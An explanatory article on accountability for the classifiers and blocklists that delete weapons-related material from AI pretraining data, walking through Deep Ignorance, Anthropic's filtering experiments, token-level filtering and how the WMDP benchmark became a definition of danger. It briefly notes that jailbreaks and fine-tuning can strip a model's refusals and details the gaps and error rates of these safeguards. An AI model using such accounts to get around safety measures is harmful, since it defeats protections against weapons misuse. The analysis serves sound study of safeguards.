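# Accountability for the classifiers that remove hazardous material from AI training data

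## What are hazard filters, and what would holding them to account mean?

A hazard filter is software that searches the material an AI model will learn from and deletes documents the filter's designers consider too dangerous. It may be a word list, a classifier (a program that sorts documents into categories and gives each a score), or both in sequence. Filters usually target texts that could help someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and some developers now also delete material on attacking computers.

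Most of this deletion happens before or during pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text by working through a vast collection of documents called a corpus. Most of the model's knowledge comes from the corpus. A corpus can also contain data other than text. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the pretraining data for a family of protein models. They call pretraining filtering one of the most common safeguards for open-weight language models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify.

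Developers do this filtering in private, on more data than anyone could check by reading, and they choose how to define danger. Accountability concerns those choices and the mistakes that follow from them.

### One paper's route out of a corpus

*MicroRNA Profile in Peripheral Blood Mononuclear Cells from Hepatitis B Virus* (Yu, Li and Li, 2018) compares microRNAs, short strands of RNA that help regulate genes, in blood cells from hepatitis B patients and healthy donors. It reports 45 that were more abundant in the patients and 62 that were less abundant. The aim was to understand how the virus damages the liver. The abstract contains nothing on growing, altering or spreading a virus.

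A copy of that abstract later turned up in the training data that O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) assembled to test hazard filtering for their paper *Deep Ignorance*. The team came from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the University of Oxford. Most of their text came from a cleaned-up crawl of the English-language web, but the hepatitis abstract was among 31 million documents from Semantic Scholar, a search service for academic papers, that the team had set aside for the final stretch of pretraining.

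The abstract went through two checks. The first was a blocklist of 6,178 technical terms. Documents containing fewer than two of them, about nine in ten, went straight into training. The abstract evidently contained enough listed terms to go on to the second check. It uses "bioinformatics" twice, and that word appears in the published sample of the list. The second check was a classifier that the team had trained on nearly 200,000 labelled documents. It gave each document a score between 0 and 1, roughly an estimated probability that the text held the unwanted knowledge. The team set the threshold, the score above which the software deletes a document, at 0.0105, or about one chance in a hundred if read as a probability. The hepatitis abstract scored higher, so the software deleted it.

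No step notifies an author. The software deletes only a copy, and the paper stays in the journal and in Semantic Scholar. People who use the finished model can't spot the gap either, because a thin answer about hepatitis B could reflect a deletion or just an obscure subject. The team also refilled the space with documents that the blocklist had flagged and the classifier had then passed, so the share of science in the mix stayed about the same. The deletion is public only because O'Brien and colleagues printed a few randomly chosen examples in an appendix. Others on the same pages are a news story about oil prices during the Omicron wave of Covid-19 and a Wikipedia article on a college basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short.

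Whether the hepatitis deletion was a mistake depends on the definition of hazard. The team was filtering for proxy knowledge, meaning publishable knowledge that is close to a dangerous subject and that researchers use as a stand-in for the dangerous knowledge itself. Their target covered topics such as reverse genetics, viral vectors and modified pathogens with pandemic potential. A profile of patients' microRNAs fits none of these well, and most virologists would probably call the deletion an error. The paper does not judge this case, though it concedes that the filters "likely have high false-positive rates". The team had deliberately leaned towards over-filtering. Losing one abstract hardly affects a model, but if the same threshold also removes most of the papers around it, the model may lose a good part of a subject.

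### Why developers delete before training

Most developers teach their models to refuse dangerous requests, but a model trained on unfiltered data still has the dangerous knowledge. Users can reach it with a jailbreak, a prompt worded to get round the refusal, or with fine-tuning, a short round of extra training that changes how the model behaves. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) argues that removing a capability is extremely hard once a model has acquired it in pretraining. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also argues for starting with the data, because it is hard to make a model "unlearn" something completely with existing methods without damaging its other abilities.

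The case for filtering is strongest for open-weight models. A company that runs its model on its own servers can watch the traffic, block requests and patch weaknesses. Once the model's files are public, it can do none of this reliably. Anyone can fine-tune the refusals away, often cheaply, and can often strip out the safety software too, as AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) explains. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post that accompanied the paper, gives the intuition that even a fully jailbroken model is of little help to an attacker if it never learned the dangerous material. The experimental evidence for this is mixed.

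A recent commercial example comes from Moonshot, a Beijing company. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reported that Moonshot had removed cyber-related data from the training of its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro while keeping general coding material. According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the company removed the data from two fairly late stages of training: mid-training and the reinforcement learning that followed, in which a model practises tasks and receives scores.

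AISI also notes that developers have sometimes cited filtering as a justification for releasing a model's weights. Accountability matters more in these cases because the public is relying partly on a filter it cannot inspect, and the release cannot be undone.

Hazard filtering is difficult because much of the material is dual-use, meaning it can be used for both legitimate work and serious harm. General chemistry and biology help both students and poisoners, and Chen and colleagues treat it as an open question how precisely a filter can separate the two uses.

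### Counting the errors

A filter can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a harmless document it removes, and a false negative is a hazardous document it keeps. Suppose a corpus has 1,000 documents, of which 10 are hazardous. The filter removes 30 documents, including 9 of the hazardous ones.

| | Removed | Kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Harmless | 21 | 969 | 990 |
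| Total | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of hazardous documents that the filter removed, here 9 out of 10, or 90%. The false-negative rate is the share it missed, 10%. Precision is the share of removed documents that were hazardous, 9 out of 30, or 30%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless documents that the filter removed, 21 out of 990, or about 2.1%.

A developer could therefore correctly announce that its filter keeps almost 98% of harmless documents, and a critic could correctly reply that seven in ten of the deleted documents were harmless. The gap exists because hazardous text is rare, and it widens as that text gets rarer. If only 1 document in 1,000 were hazardous, the same recall and false-positive rate would give a precision of about 4%. The web portion of the corpus in *Deep Ignorance* held about 410 million documents, and a false-positive rate of 2.1% on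 a collection that size would mean deleting roughly 8.6 million harmless documents.

These rates also depend on the threshold. Lowering it catches more hazardous documents but also removes more harmless ones, so recall rises and precision usually falls. O'Brien and colleagues built one version of their filter with a threshold of 0.5 instead of 0.0105. Of the 89 million documents in the final stretch of training, that version removed about 2% instead of about 5%, or some 2.6 million fewer documents.

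An outsider would learn very little from the published threshold alone, though. Chen and colleagues used a different classifier with its own scale, so although their threshold of 0.939 sounds far more lenient, nobody can compare the two figures without knowing how each classifier scores real documents.

### Filters that do a different job

Developers run several other kinds of filter, and public statements often don't distinguish between them. Quality filters remove duplicates, boilerplate and badly written pages. Other routine steps remove personal data and adult sites, the latter sometimes just by counting "dirty words" (Ball and Hackemann, 2026, in *Position*). A developer can truthfully say that it filters its training data for safety without having a hazard filter. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, lists the removal of duplicates, personal information and sexual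 content under safety, and leaves "tailored proactive detection for individual harms" for later.

Toxicity filters remove abusive or hateful language. They resemble hazard filters technically, but O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the two have different effects. Toxicity is a tendency that requires no precise knowledge, whereas making a pathogen more dangerous takes exact facts. Those facts appear in only a small part of the corpus, so deleting that part might plausibly leave the model ignorant of them. The team offers this hypothesis to explain why filtering out toxic text has sometimes produced models that are easier to attack. If it is correct, the success or failure of toxicity filters is weak evidence of how well hazard filters work.

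The classifiers that screen a deployed model's conversations are the easiest to confuse with hazard filters, since they often cover the same subjects. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, reported that Anthropic's systems blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered the chikungunya virus, with a focus on its transmissibility and ability to evade immunity. A grant application is an ordinary scientific document, but Anthropic counted this one among research that could have led to biological weapons, which makes it a clear example of dual use.

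A company can also switch conversation screening on and off. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes a long stretch in which Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers were not running on exchanges with its contractors. Switching them back on takes no retraining. A hazard filter can't be switched on and off this way, because its deletions have already shaped the model by the time anyone uses it. When screening blocks a request, the person at least knows that something happened and can rephrase or complain, but Yu and colleagues had no comparable chance to notice and respond.

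### Four questions about accountability

Accountability for hazard filters covers four separable questions: who sets the criteria, who must explain them and to whom, who can measure the errors, and who can get a decision changed. The term is often used more narrowly, to mean little more than openness.

The filtering criteria are the written rules, labelled examples, word lists and cut-offs that define what the filter counts as hazardous. Responsibility for them can be spread out. In the hepatitis case, no one person decided that microRNAs in hepatitis patients were dangerous. The specialists behind an existing benchmark, a standard test of hazardous knowledge, had supplied labelled papers. A language model extracted the blocklist terms from those papers, and the *Deep Ignorance* team picked the cut-off. The team says it adopted the benchmark as its target and did not try to draw the line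 between acceptable and unacceptable knowledge.

Developers have explained little about their filters. O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that several leading developers had mentioned filtering for harmful content, but none had given precise details of what or how much they removed, how they did it, or how they judged the result. Moonshot went further in 2026 by publishing its model's hacking scores with and without the deletions, but Maier points out that outsiders cannot check the comparison and that the announcement gives no information about the training data. Fear of spreading the hazard is one motive for silence. EleutherAI names two others, competition and the risk of copyright lawsuits, but neither is a reason to withhold the criteria from a reviewer bound to secrecy. How much developers should disclose therefore depends on the audience. A government laboratory could safely receive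 an account that would be reckless to post online, while a hepatologist might only need to know whether the filter covers her field.

Measuring a filter's errors requires access to both the deleted and the kept documents. False positives are fairly easy to find among the deleted documents. In the example above, only one of the 970 kept documents is a false negative, so a reviewer would have to read a great many to estimate the rate. O'Brien and colleagues were unusually open, but they did not measure their filters' accuracy on the actual training data because labelling enough of it was too hard. They also withheld the deleted documents as a precaution.

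Accountability also includes the power to get a decision changed. Ball and Hackemann, writing about how companies and governments could turn AI safety methods into tools of censorship, worry about users who can't see such decisions and have no recourse against them. With hazard filters, recourse is difficult even when the developer is willing. If a developer agreed that the hepatitis paper should have stayed in the training data, the developer would have to wait for the next training run or add the paper in a later round of training. Training is expensive. The pretraining runs for *Deep Ignorance*, on models far smaller than the commercial ones, were covered by a computing contract worth $476,000.

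In a footnote, O'Brien and colleagues suggest an easier remedy for a company that hosts its own model. The company could keep the dual-use material out of the model and let trusted users look it up in a restricted database. Someone would still have to decide which users to trust and respond to researchers who are refused access.

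## How does a filter turn a definition of danger into deleted documents?

Before a computer can search a corpus for "knowledge that would help someone start an epidemic", someone has to turn that idea into examples, words and numbers, and each conversion slightly changes what counts as dangerous. The best documented conversions are those behind the paper *Deep Ignorance*, which appeared in August 2025, was revised in February 2026, and comes with its filtering code.

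### Papers in place of a definition

O'Brien and colleagues used WMDP-Bio, the biology part of the multiple-choice Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, in place of a definition of dangerous biology. The benchmark's makers had also sorted research papers from PubMed, an index of biomedical literature, into two piles. The "forget" pile holds 24,453 papers containing proxy knowledge, including the papers the benchmark's questions draw on, and the "retain" pile holds 66,360 papers on general biology. In practice, "hazardous" therefore meant "resembling a paper in the forget pile".

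The makers chose papers for the retain pile partly by keyword, leaving out those that matched the exam's topics, so a harmless paper on a sensitive subject had little chance of getting in. A filter trained on these two piles will therefore have few examples of safe research close to the boundary. The makers did not share their keywords or say which paper each exam question came from, so O'Brien and colleagues could not trace how the boundary came about.

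### From papers to a word list

The team gave 15,231 of the forget papers to Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight language model from Meta, and held others back for testing. For each paper, Llama listed technical terms that rarely appear outside science. The team instructed it to skip words that Covid-19 had made common, such as "pandemic" and "coronavirus". In a second round, Llama judged each term separately for relevance to biological risk. The paper mentions no human check of individual terms.

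The team also dropped terms that were too common in ordinary biology. It tested several cut-offs on held-out papers and chose 0.4, which left 6,178 terms. O'Brien and colleagues describe this cut-off inconsistently. In one sentence, proxy papers must account for at least 40% of a term's occurrences. In another, 0.4 is the ratio of the term's presence in proxy papers to its presence in general biology papers. If that means four proxy papers for every ten general ones, the proxy share is only about 29% (4 in 14). The released code should show which rule the team used. Under either rule, a term can stay on the list even if most of its appearances are in ordinary biology.

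The paper prints 100 terms drawn at random from the list. Some are obviously connected to dangerous viruses, such as "filoviruses", the family that includes Ebola. Many others are everyday terms in laboratories and clinics. They include "bioinformatics", the use of computing to analyse biological data; "taq dna polymerase", an enzyme for routine DNA copying; and "dneasy blood and tissue kit", a commercial product for extracting DNA. "Microcephaly", a condition in which a baby's head is unusually small, probably made the list because the Zika virus can cause it. The sample also includes "coronaviruses", although the instructions had ruled out "coronavirus".

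Two listed terms are enough to trigger the blocklist, though one sentence in the paper says it takes more than two. So if a plant geneticist extracted DNA with that kit and copied it with that enzyme, her methods section would trigger it.

This would matter little if the blocklist only selected documents for a closer look. But in the setup that O'Brien and colleagues describe as their most effective, called the "weak filter", the classifier checked only the final stretch of training data. In the main pretraining corpus, which made up most of the data, the blocklist alone determined what the software deleted. The hepatitis abstract got a second check because it was in the final stretch. If a copy had been on a web page in the main corpus, the software would have deleted it without a second check.

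### From labelled examples to a score

The classifier is a version of ModernBERT-Large, a fairly small language model that researchers often adapt for sorting text. Its 198,184 training examples came from three kinds of source.

| Source of the example | Labelled hazardous | Labelled harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Existing labelled collections | 15,231 | 59,041 |
| Rewrites by a language model | 45,801 | 18,575 |
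| Web documents labelled by Llama | 6,485 | 53,051 |
| Total | 67,517 | 130,667 |

The benchmark's examples are almost all scientific papers, but the web also contains lectures, exam questions and news. The team therefore had a smaller Llama model rewrite each hazardous paper as an article, a lecture and an exam. As a result, about two-thirds of the hazardous examples are the model's paraphrases, and fewer than a quarter are papers that the benchmark's experts picked.

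The harmless examples include the benchmark's collections on other subjects, one of which covers attacking computers, so this classifier learned to pass hacking material. That is reasonable in a biology filter, but it means that "harmless" in the table only means "outside the biology the filter targets". A developer that reused the classifier as a general safety filter would let hacking material through, despite the "harmless" label.

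For the web documents, Llama 3.3 70B labelled about 75,000 texts that the blocklist had flagged. Its instructions were to mark a text as hazardous if it matched any item on a list of topics, to treat borderline texts as hazardous, and to lean the same way on "technical text related to COVID". It still marked only about one in nine as hazardous. The Covid instruction is a filtering criterion, just like the threshold, and it may be one reason why pandemic stories were among the deletions, although one of those stories, an article on oil prices, was not technical.

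O'Brien and colleagues published these instructions but blacked out the list of hazardous topics as a precaution. Readers therefore cannot see the only plain-language description of what counted as dangerous.

The last rule covers documents longer than 8,192 tokens (words or pieces of words), the most the classifier can take in at once. The team cut these documents into chunks and deleted the whole document if any chunk scored above the threshold. This catches a dangerous page in a long text, which averaging the scores could have missed, but it also makes long harmless documents more likely to be deleted. If each chunk of a harmless textbook had a 1% chance of scoring too high, independently of the others, a textbook of 20 chunks would have a 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%, chance of being deleted. The real effect is probably smaller because chunks of the same book resemble one another, but harmless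 books and theses would still be deleted more often than short documents.

### How much to delete

Once the team had built the blocklist and the classifier, it could make the filter stricter or looser without changing the definition of danger. It trained models on several versions of the data. The table shows how much each version of the filter removed from the main corpus of 409.9 million documents and from the 89.1 million documents used in the final stage of training. The paper has no figure for the 0.0105 threshold on the main corpus.

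| Filter | Removed from main corpus | Removed from final stretch |
|---|---|---|
| Blocklist alone | 8.42% (34.5 million) | 9.36% (8.3 million) |
| Blocklist, then classifier at 0.0105 | – | 4.96% (4.4 million) |
| Blocklist, then classifier at 0.5 | 0.94% (3.9 million) | 2.02% (1.8 million) |

On the main corpus, the strictest version of the filter deleted about nine times as many documents as the loosest. Both versions used the same source papers, blocklist and corpus, so the difference of about 30.7 million documents came entirely from whether a classifier was run as a second check and where its cut-off was set. The strictest version is also the simplest because it omits the classifier, which is used only to keep documents that the blocklist has flagged.

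The same figures show how strict the 0.0105 threshold was. In the final stretch, the classifier removed about 53% of the documents that reached it at that threshold, compared with about 22% at a threshold of 0.5. On the main corpus, a threshold of 0.5 removed about 11% of the flagged documents. That is almost exactly the share of flagged web documents that Llama had labelled hazardous, as one would expect from a classifier trained partly on Llama's labels. Llama had already labelled borderline cases as hazardous, so the 0.0105 threshold made an already cautious filter more cautious.

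The paper says O'Brien and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.0105 because it removed about 5% of the documents in the final stretch. They worked backwards from a share of documents to a score, so the threshold was in effect a quota. They say they did little fine-tuning of such settings, to avoid fitting the filter too closely to their tests. A quota is defensible in an experiment on whether filtering can work at all, but it would be hard to justify as a rule for a commercial model, because nobody had measured whether 5% of those documents were hazardous. About a third of the documents in the final stretch were academic papers, and the same quota on a corpus with less science would have made the filter remove more ordinary text.

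The stricter settings did lower the model's scores on the benchmark's harder questions, where guessing would yield 25%. EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, the web page that documents the released models, reports an average of 33.7% when the team used the 0.5 threshold throughout training and 30.5% when it used 0.0105. How many harmless papers a developer should give up for that three-point reduction is a question of values, on which a virologist and a biosecurity official might well disagree.

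### What a developer can afford to scan

Llama 3.3 70B labelled 75,000 documents for *Deep Ignorance* but did not do the filtering itself, because running it on all the training data would have taken roughly two and a half times as much computing as training one of the team's own models. A language model performs about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it processes. For Llama's 70 billion parameters and the 550 billion tokens used in training, that comes to about 7.7 × 10²² operations, compared with about 3.1 × 10²² for the training run. The blocklist runs simple text searches on ordinary processors, and it left little text for the classifier to process. Building and running the whole filter took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

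The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the evidence on AI risks, also lists high cost as an obstacle to filtering large datasets, along with filtering errors and damage to data quality. At Anthropic, cost influenced which definition of danger the filter would apply. Chen and colleagues wanted to remove material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They tested six methods by their own count, which amount to five basic designs, two of which came in two versions.

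One design used a "constitution", a written statement of what counts as harmful. Chen and colleagues gave it to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large commercial model at the time, and asked the model to flag documents that violated it. A second version of the constitution focused on a different aspect of the weapons. An outsider could review this design more easily than the others because its criteria are in ordinary prose. Chen and colleagues did not print the text they used, but they point to an example in earlier work.

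Another design, the fine-tuned constitutional classifier, learned from examples labelled harmful or harmless. It ran on a model much smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models.

The method that needed the least compute measured how densely names from a list of those calling for extra caution occurred in a document. A few dangerous names in a thick textbook produce a low density, so this method is less likely to flag long texts, while the chunk rule in *Deep Ignorance* is more likely to. FastText, which needed the second-least compute, learns which pairs of neighbouring words are typical of harmful text, regardless of where they occur in the document.

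The remaining design compared two language models and needed no written rule. A language model gives a probability to each token that might come next, and its loss on a text is the average of −log *p* over the tokens that actually came next. The loss is low when the model predicts the text well. The team made a "canary" model that specialised in harmful content, either by fine-tuning it on harmful documents or by putting such documents in its prompt. It then compared the losses:

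score = loss of the ordinary model − loss of the canary model

Suppose the ordinary model's average uncertainty about each token of a document equals that of a choice among 20 equally likely options, and the canary model's equals that of a choice among 8. The score is ln 20 − ln 8, or about 0.92, which suggests that the document resembles the harmful examples. The two models would predict a page about gardening about equally well, so its score would be close to zero.

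Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents with which to compare the designs, so they generated some. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful produced the harmful documents by answering questions from the WMDP benchmark. The standard version produced the harmless ones by answering ordinary chemistry and biology questions from another exam. Anthropic therefore used WMDP as a proxy for danger, as *Deep Ignorance* did.

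On these artificial documents, Sonnet with the constitution did best, and the small fine-tuned classifier was a close second. Sonnet was too expensive to run over an entire corpus, so the small classifier did the scanning. The comparison of losses also used Sonnet, so it was too expensive as well.

The team also tried combining the small classifier with the other methods. Adding the list of names brought no consistent benefit, perhaps because the classifier already caught most documents containing them. When the team added Sonnet and its constitution as a second step, models trained on the resulting data unexpectedly did slightly better on the harmful questions than models trained on unfiltered data. Chen and colleagues suggest that real documents differ from the artificial ones in their test. They also suspect that harm is too subtle to specify in a simple prompt, and that a classifier can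 learn more from labelled examples.

If that is right, the filter that Anthropic selected is harder for outsiders to review. A biosecurity expert could read a constitution in an afternoon and dispute a sentence in it. But any written rules could affect this filter only through the labelled examples, so a reviewer would have to study thousands of those and then test what the classifier learned from them.

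Chen and colleagues also set their threshold differently from O'Brien and colleagues. They trained models on data filtered at several thresholds, compared the models' harmful and harmless abilities, and highlighted 0.939, where the harmful score fell and the others did not drop significantly. Unlike a quota, this method bases the threshold on its measured effects. But it requires a training run for each threshold, and it can protect only the harmless abilities that are tested. Their post does not include the share of documents the filter removed at 0.939.

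### Removing passages instead of documents

All these filters keep or delete whole documents. Rathi and Radford instead filtered individual tokens, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They had reason to think that short passages matter, because GPT-2, an early language model Radford helped build, learned some basic French from English documents that contained only occasional French phrases. A document filter must either keep such passages or delete the entire documents that contain them.

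About 77% of the educational web pages that Rathi and Radford used contained at least one medical token. A document-level classifier flagged 18% of the pages, but only half of the tokens in those pages were medical, so deleting the flagged pages would have discarded about one harmless token for every medical one.

A token can be removed in two ways. With "loss masking", the model still receives the medical words as context for what follows, but it isn't trained to predict them. "Removal" also replaces each medical word with a blank marker, so the model never receives the word. Masking keeps sentences readable, but the model may still learn something from the medical words. Removal prevents this but leaves gaps in the text.

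Deciding which tokens are medical took another series of choices by people and machines. Rathi and Radford began with a written definition, based mostly on the topics of three medical benchmarks. It includes neurology, virology and the pharmaceutical industry, but excludes psychiatry, epidemiology, pregnancy and health policy. A doctor might draw these lines elsewhere, but she can see where they are because the definition is written down.

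The researchers then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, each of which responds to some kind of content. One Claude model wrote a description of each feature, and another judged from the description whether the feature was medical. After the researchers discarded unreliable descriptions, 600 medical features remained. A token counted as medical if at least two of these features responded to it very strongly, at four standard deviations above their average. The researchers extended the label to neighbouring tokens that drew any response from a medical feature, so it would cover all of "insert the catheter" and not just the last word. Rathi and Radford say they chose these settings mostly by looking at the results.

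Like Sonnet at Anthropic, this procedure was too expensive to run on a whole corpus, so the researchers used it to label a sample and trained a much smaller classifier on the labels. That classifier uses the words on both sides of a token, because "virus", for example, can be a term from medicine or computer security.

For the threshold, Rathi and Radford normally took the value with the highest F1 score on held-back text. F1 combines precision and recall into one number:

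F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The filter with 30% precision and 90% recall in the earlier example would have an F1 of 0.45. F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, but a developer worried about pandemics might reasonably care far more about recall. The researchers also tried thresholds that removed from 3% to 50% of all tokens.

With token filtering, a list of deleted documents would no longer be much use to reviewers, because most documents would stay in the corpus with parts missing or masked. For the hepatitis abstract, a reviewer would want to know which phrases the model never learned from and whether the rest still made sense. Error rates would also need a new unit, since a filter could wrongly remove very few tokens overall and still take out the key term in every paper on a subject.

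A developer that kept the labels would have a word-by-word record of the filter's decisions. Reviewers could learn much more from it than from a list of titles. If the subject were weapons instead of medicine, the record would also be a guide to the most dangerous passages in the corpus, so the developer would have to guard it closely.

The more recent *DETER* (2026), which also uses medicine as its stand-in, combines filtering with "suppression", a form of training that pushes the model away from selected medical text. A harmless document that the classifier wrongly flags may be left out of ordinary training and, if the developer also selects it for suppression, may push the model away from its contents. The same classifier sorted some of the text used to test the finished models, so both the filter and that test could miss a branch of medicine that the classifier failed to recognise. The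 outside benchmarks in *DETER* would catch only some of these gaps.

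## Who writes the filtering criteria?

Outsiders can trace the filtering criteria used in *Deep Ignorance* to named people, published papers and specific language models. Only a few sentences about the largest companies' filters are public, and outsiders can't tell from them who wrote the criteria.

### Company staff

OpenAI gave one of the fuller commercial accounts in August 2025, when it released two open-weight models under the name gpt-oss. According to the *gpt-oss* model card, OpenAI filtered the pretraining data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", by reusing the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) filters from GPT-4o, a commercial model from May 2024. OpenAI had disclosed little about those filters in its 2024 system card for GPT-4o, which only lists CBRN among the material that its moderation tool and safety classifiers removed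 from the training data.

The criteria therefore existed by 2024, and OpenAI's staff presumably wrote or commissioned them. Neither card includes the labelled examples, the threshold, or the names or professions of the people who wrote the criteria.

OpenAI reused GPT-4o's filter for gpt-oss, but a threshold that was sensible for the first model could be too lenient for the second. GPT-4o ran on OpenAI's own servers, where the company could monitor how people used it. OpenAI gave up that control when it released gpt-oss's weights, and outsiders can't tell whether it adjusted the threshold.

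*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), an OpenAI paper on how much harm an attacker could do with gpt-oss, reports that the company also "downsampled" several biology-related datasets by a factor of about two, so the models trained on roughly half as much of them. If OpenAI chose what to drop at random, a paper on plant breeding in one of those datasets was as likely to be removed as a paper on viruses. This was a decision about a whole subject, and an audit of the classifier would not detect it.

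OpenAI's descriptions of a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, are vaguer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* lists "safety filtering" next to quality filtering and the removal of duplicates. The phrase could describe a filter for pathogens or one for pornography. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* attributes part of an improvement in alignment, meaning how reliably the model behaves as intended, to "the composition of our pre-training data". Improving alignment is a different goal from keeping knowledge of weapons out of the model.

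Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* system card, which also covers Claude Mythos 5, is about as brief. It reports "several data cleaning and filtering methods, including deduplication and classification". That sentence does not specify what the classifiers were meant to detect. The CBRN constitution and the list of dangerous names that Chen and colleagues tested in 2025 were Anthropic's own, but their post describes an experiment and does not report that any released Claude model used the filter.

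The same card does show how Anthropic separates trusted users from ordinary ones. Vetted partners who defend critical software get Mythos 5, and everyone else gets Fable 5, which has extra safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. The two models have identical weights, so anything Anthropic deleted from the corpus is missing for both groups, and vetting doesn't restore access to it.

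Google and Meta had both mentioned filtering by 2025, in documents on their Gemma 3 and Llama 4 models, but O'Brien and colleagues counted both among the developers that gave no precise details. Google also used the phrase "safety filtering" without defining it in its 2025 model cards for Gemini 2.5.

### The experts behind WMDP

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) lists more than 50 authors at 21 institutions. The two lead authors, Nathaniel Li and Alexander Pan, are machine-learning researchers. The senior authors are Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI and is now Meta's AI chief. Another author, Jimmy Ba, listed the AI developer xAI as his affiliation.

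Much of the biological expertise seems to have come from a small part of the field. Five authors belonged to SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and Kevin Esvelt runs a laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). A grant page on Manifund, a site that channels donations to research projects, lists Esvelt's lab as a source of experts. The page doesn't mention WMDP by name, but the project it describes has the same leaders and plan. At the time, Li was a third-year undergraduate and Pan was a doctoral student.

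The page also shows that the project requested $280,000 to pay consultants and contractors, and that Manifund approved $190,000 because no more money was available. Hendrycks, who recommended the grant and approved the budget, disclosed that he was also advising the project. One stated aim was to inform the standards that NIST, the US standards agency, was preparing for dual-use AI models. The finished benchmark cost more than $200,000, a modest sum for something that other researchers later used as a definition of biological danger.

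To decide what counted as hazardous, Li and colleagues began with a threat model, an account of the steps an attacker would have to take. For biology, the steps were coming up with an idea for an attack, then designing, building, testing and releasing a pathogen. The team consulted outside biosecurity experts about which subjects to cover. Academics and consultants then wrote questions that an attacker might need to answer, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one.

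For biology and chemistry, two additional experts judged whether each question was too sensitive to publish. Lawyers helped check the benchmark against US export controls. The team withheld 122 biology questions as too sensitive and later used them to test the benchmark. Two language models scored about as well on the withheld questions as on the public ones, both before and after the team trained hazardous knowledge out of the models. This is decent evidence that the public questions track knowledge that is more dangerous, but it doesn't show how much harmless knowledge they also cover.

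Some of the choices are open to dispute. The benchmark has a category for viral vectors, which are viruses that scientists modify to carry genes into cells. Gene therapy depends on them. Li and colleagues acknowledged this, but they believed wide public access to information about viral vectors was "unlikely to provide significant value" and could do harm. A gene therapist, or a patient's family trying to understand a treatment, might weigh the value and harm differently.

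WMDP's developers soon removed some of the biology questions for "insufficient dual-use potential" and thanked people at Google DeepMind and OpenAI for alerting them, according to the benchmark's release notes, which Ecosyste.ms mirrors. The notes don't include the number removed, but two tallies in the WMDP paper show the biology section shrinking from 1,520 questions to 1,273. Of the 247 questions removed, 117 were about viral vectors.

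Employees of two AI developers helped to correct a definition of hazard that outside experts had written for developers to use. The correction was public, unlike any change to a commercial filter. It also showed that two rounds of expert checking had let through questions that weren't hazardous enough. The grant page had listed the risk that consultants might produce general biology instead of specific steps towards a weapon.

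The filters may not reflect the correction. The makers never publicly matched questions to papers, so nobody outside the project can check whether the papers behind the deleted questions are still in the "forget" set, where a filter would learn to treat them as dangerous.

### How a test became a definition

Li and colleagues built their collections of papers for "unlearning", extra training that makes a finished model lose selected knowledge. They mentioned filtering pretraining data only as someone else's proposal. But their files were public and labelled by experts, which was what O'Brien and colleagues needed. Chen and colleagues borrowed the questions and also used them to measure what their filtered models still knew.

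WMDP's collections are still in use. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), an unlearning paper from November, uses them as the material a model should forget. The benchmark dates from March 2024, and its makers warned that a fixed set of questions can't keep up with new threats. A filter trained on the same papers may still flag a dangerous method from 2025 if the text resembles older work, but no expert has added the new method to the collections.

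People who download the files can easily miss the makers' other reservations, and they are not bound by them. The makers left chemistry out of their unlearning experiments because they doubted that the safety benefit would outweigh the damage to the model's general abilities. They considered biology a better candidate for removal than computer security, where most knowledge helps defenders as well as attackers. They also wanted approved users, such as virologists, to have access to an unrestricted version of the model. Chen and colleagues did include chemical weapons among their targets, though they used their own criteria.

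### Language models as authors

Experts contributed less to the computer-security part of WMDP than to the biology part. Li and colleagues collected passages from GitHub, a code-sharing site, by searching for terms such as "network sniffing" and "fuzzing". Fuzzing means feeding a program unexpected input to see whether it breaks, and developers routinely do it to their own software. Mixtral, an open-weight language model from Mistral, then rated each passage from 0 to 10 for how much technical detail it contained on attacking computers. Passages that scored 9 or more went into the forget pile.

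The instructions to Mixtral were fairly careful in requiring it to reject texts that discuss hacking without enough detail to carry it out. The other pile is weaker because its search terms were subjects like "databases" and "web development", so it probably has little on defending computers. A classifier trained on the two piles would learn to separate hacking from ordinary programming, and might well classify a defender's manual as hacking.

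In *Deep Ignorance*, decisions passed back and forth between people and models:

| Decision | Who or what made it |
|---|---|
| Which biological subjects are hazardous | Li and colleagues, after consulting biosecurity experts |
| Which papers represent those subjects | WMDP's makers, starting from the papers behind their questions |
| Which terms go on the blocklist | Llama 3.3 70B, within a cut-off set by O'Brien and colleagues |
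| What a hazardous lecture or exam looks like | Llama 3.1 8B, imitating examples from Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Which web pages are hazardous | Llama 3.3 70B, following the team's instructions |
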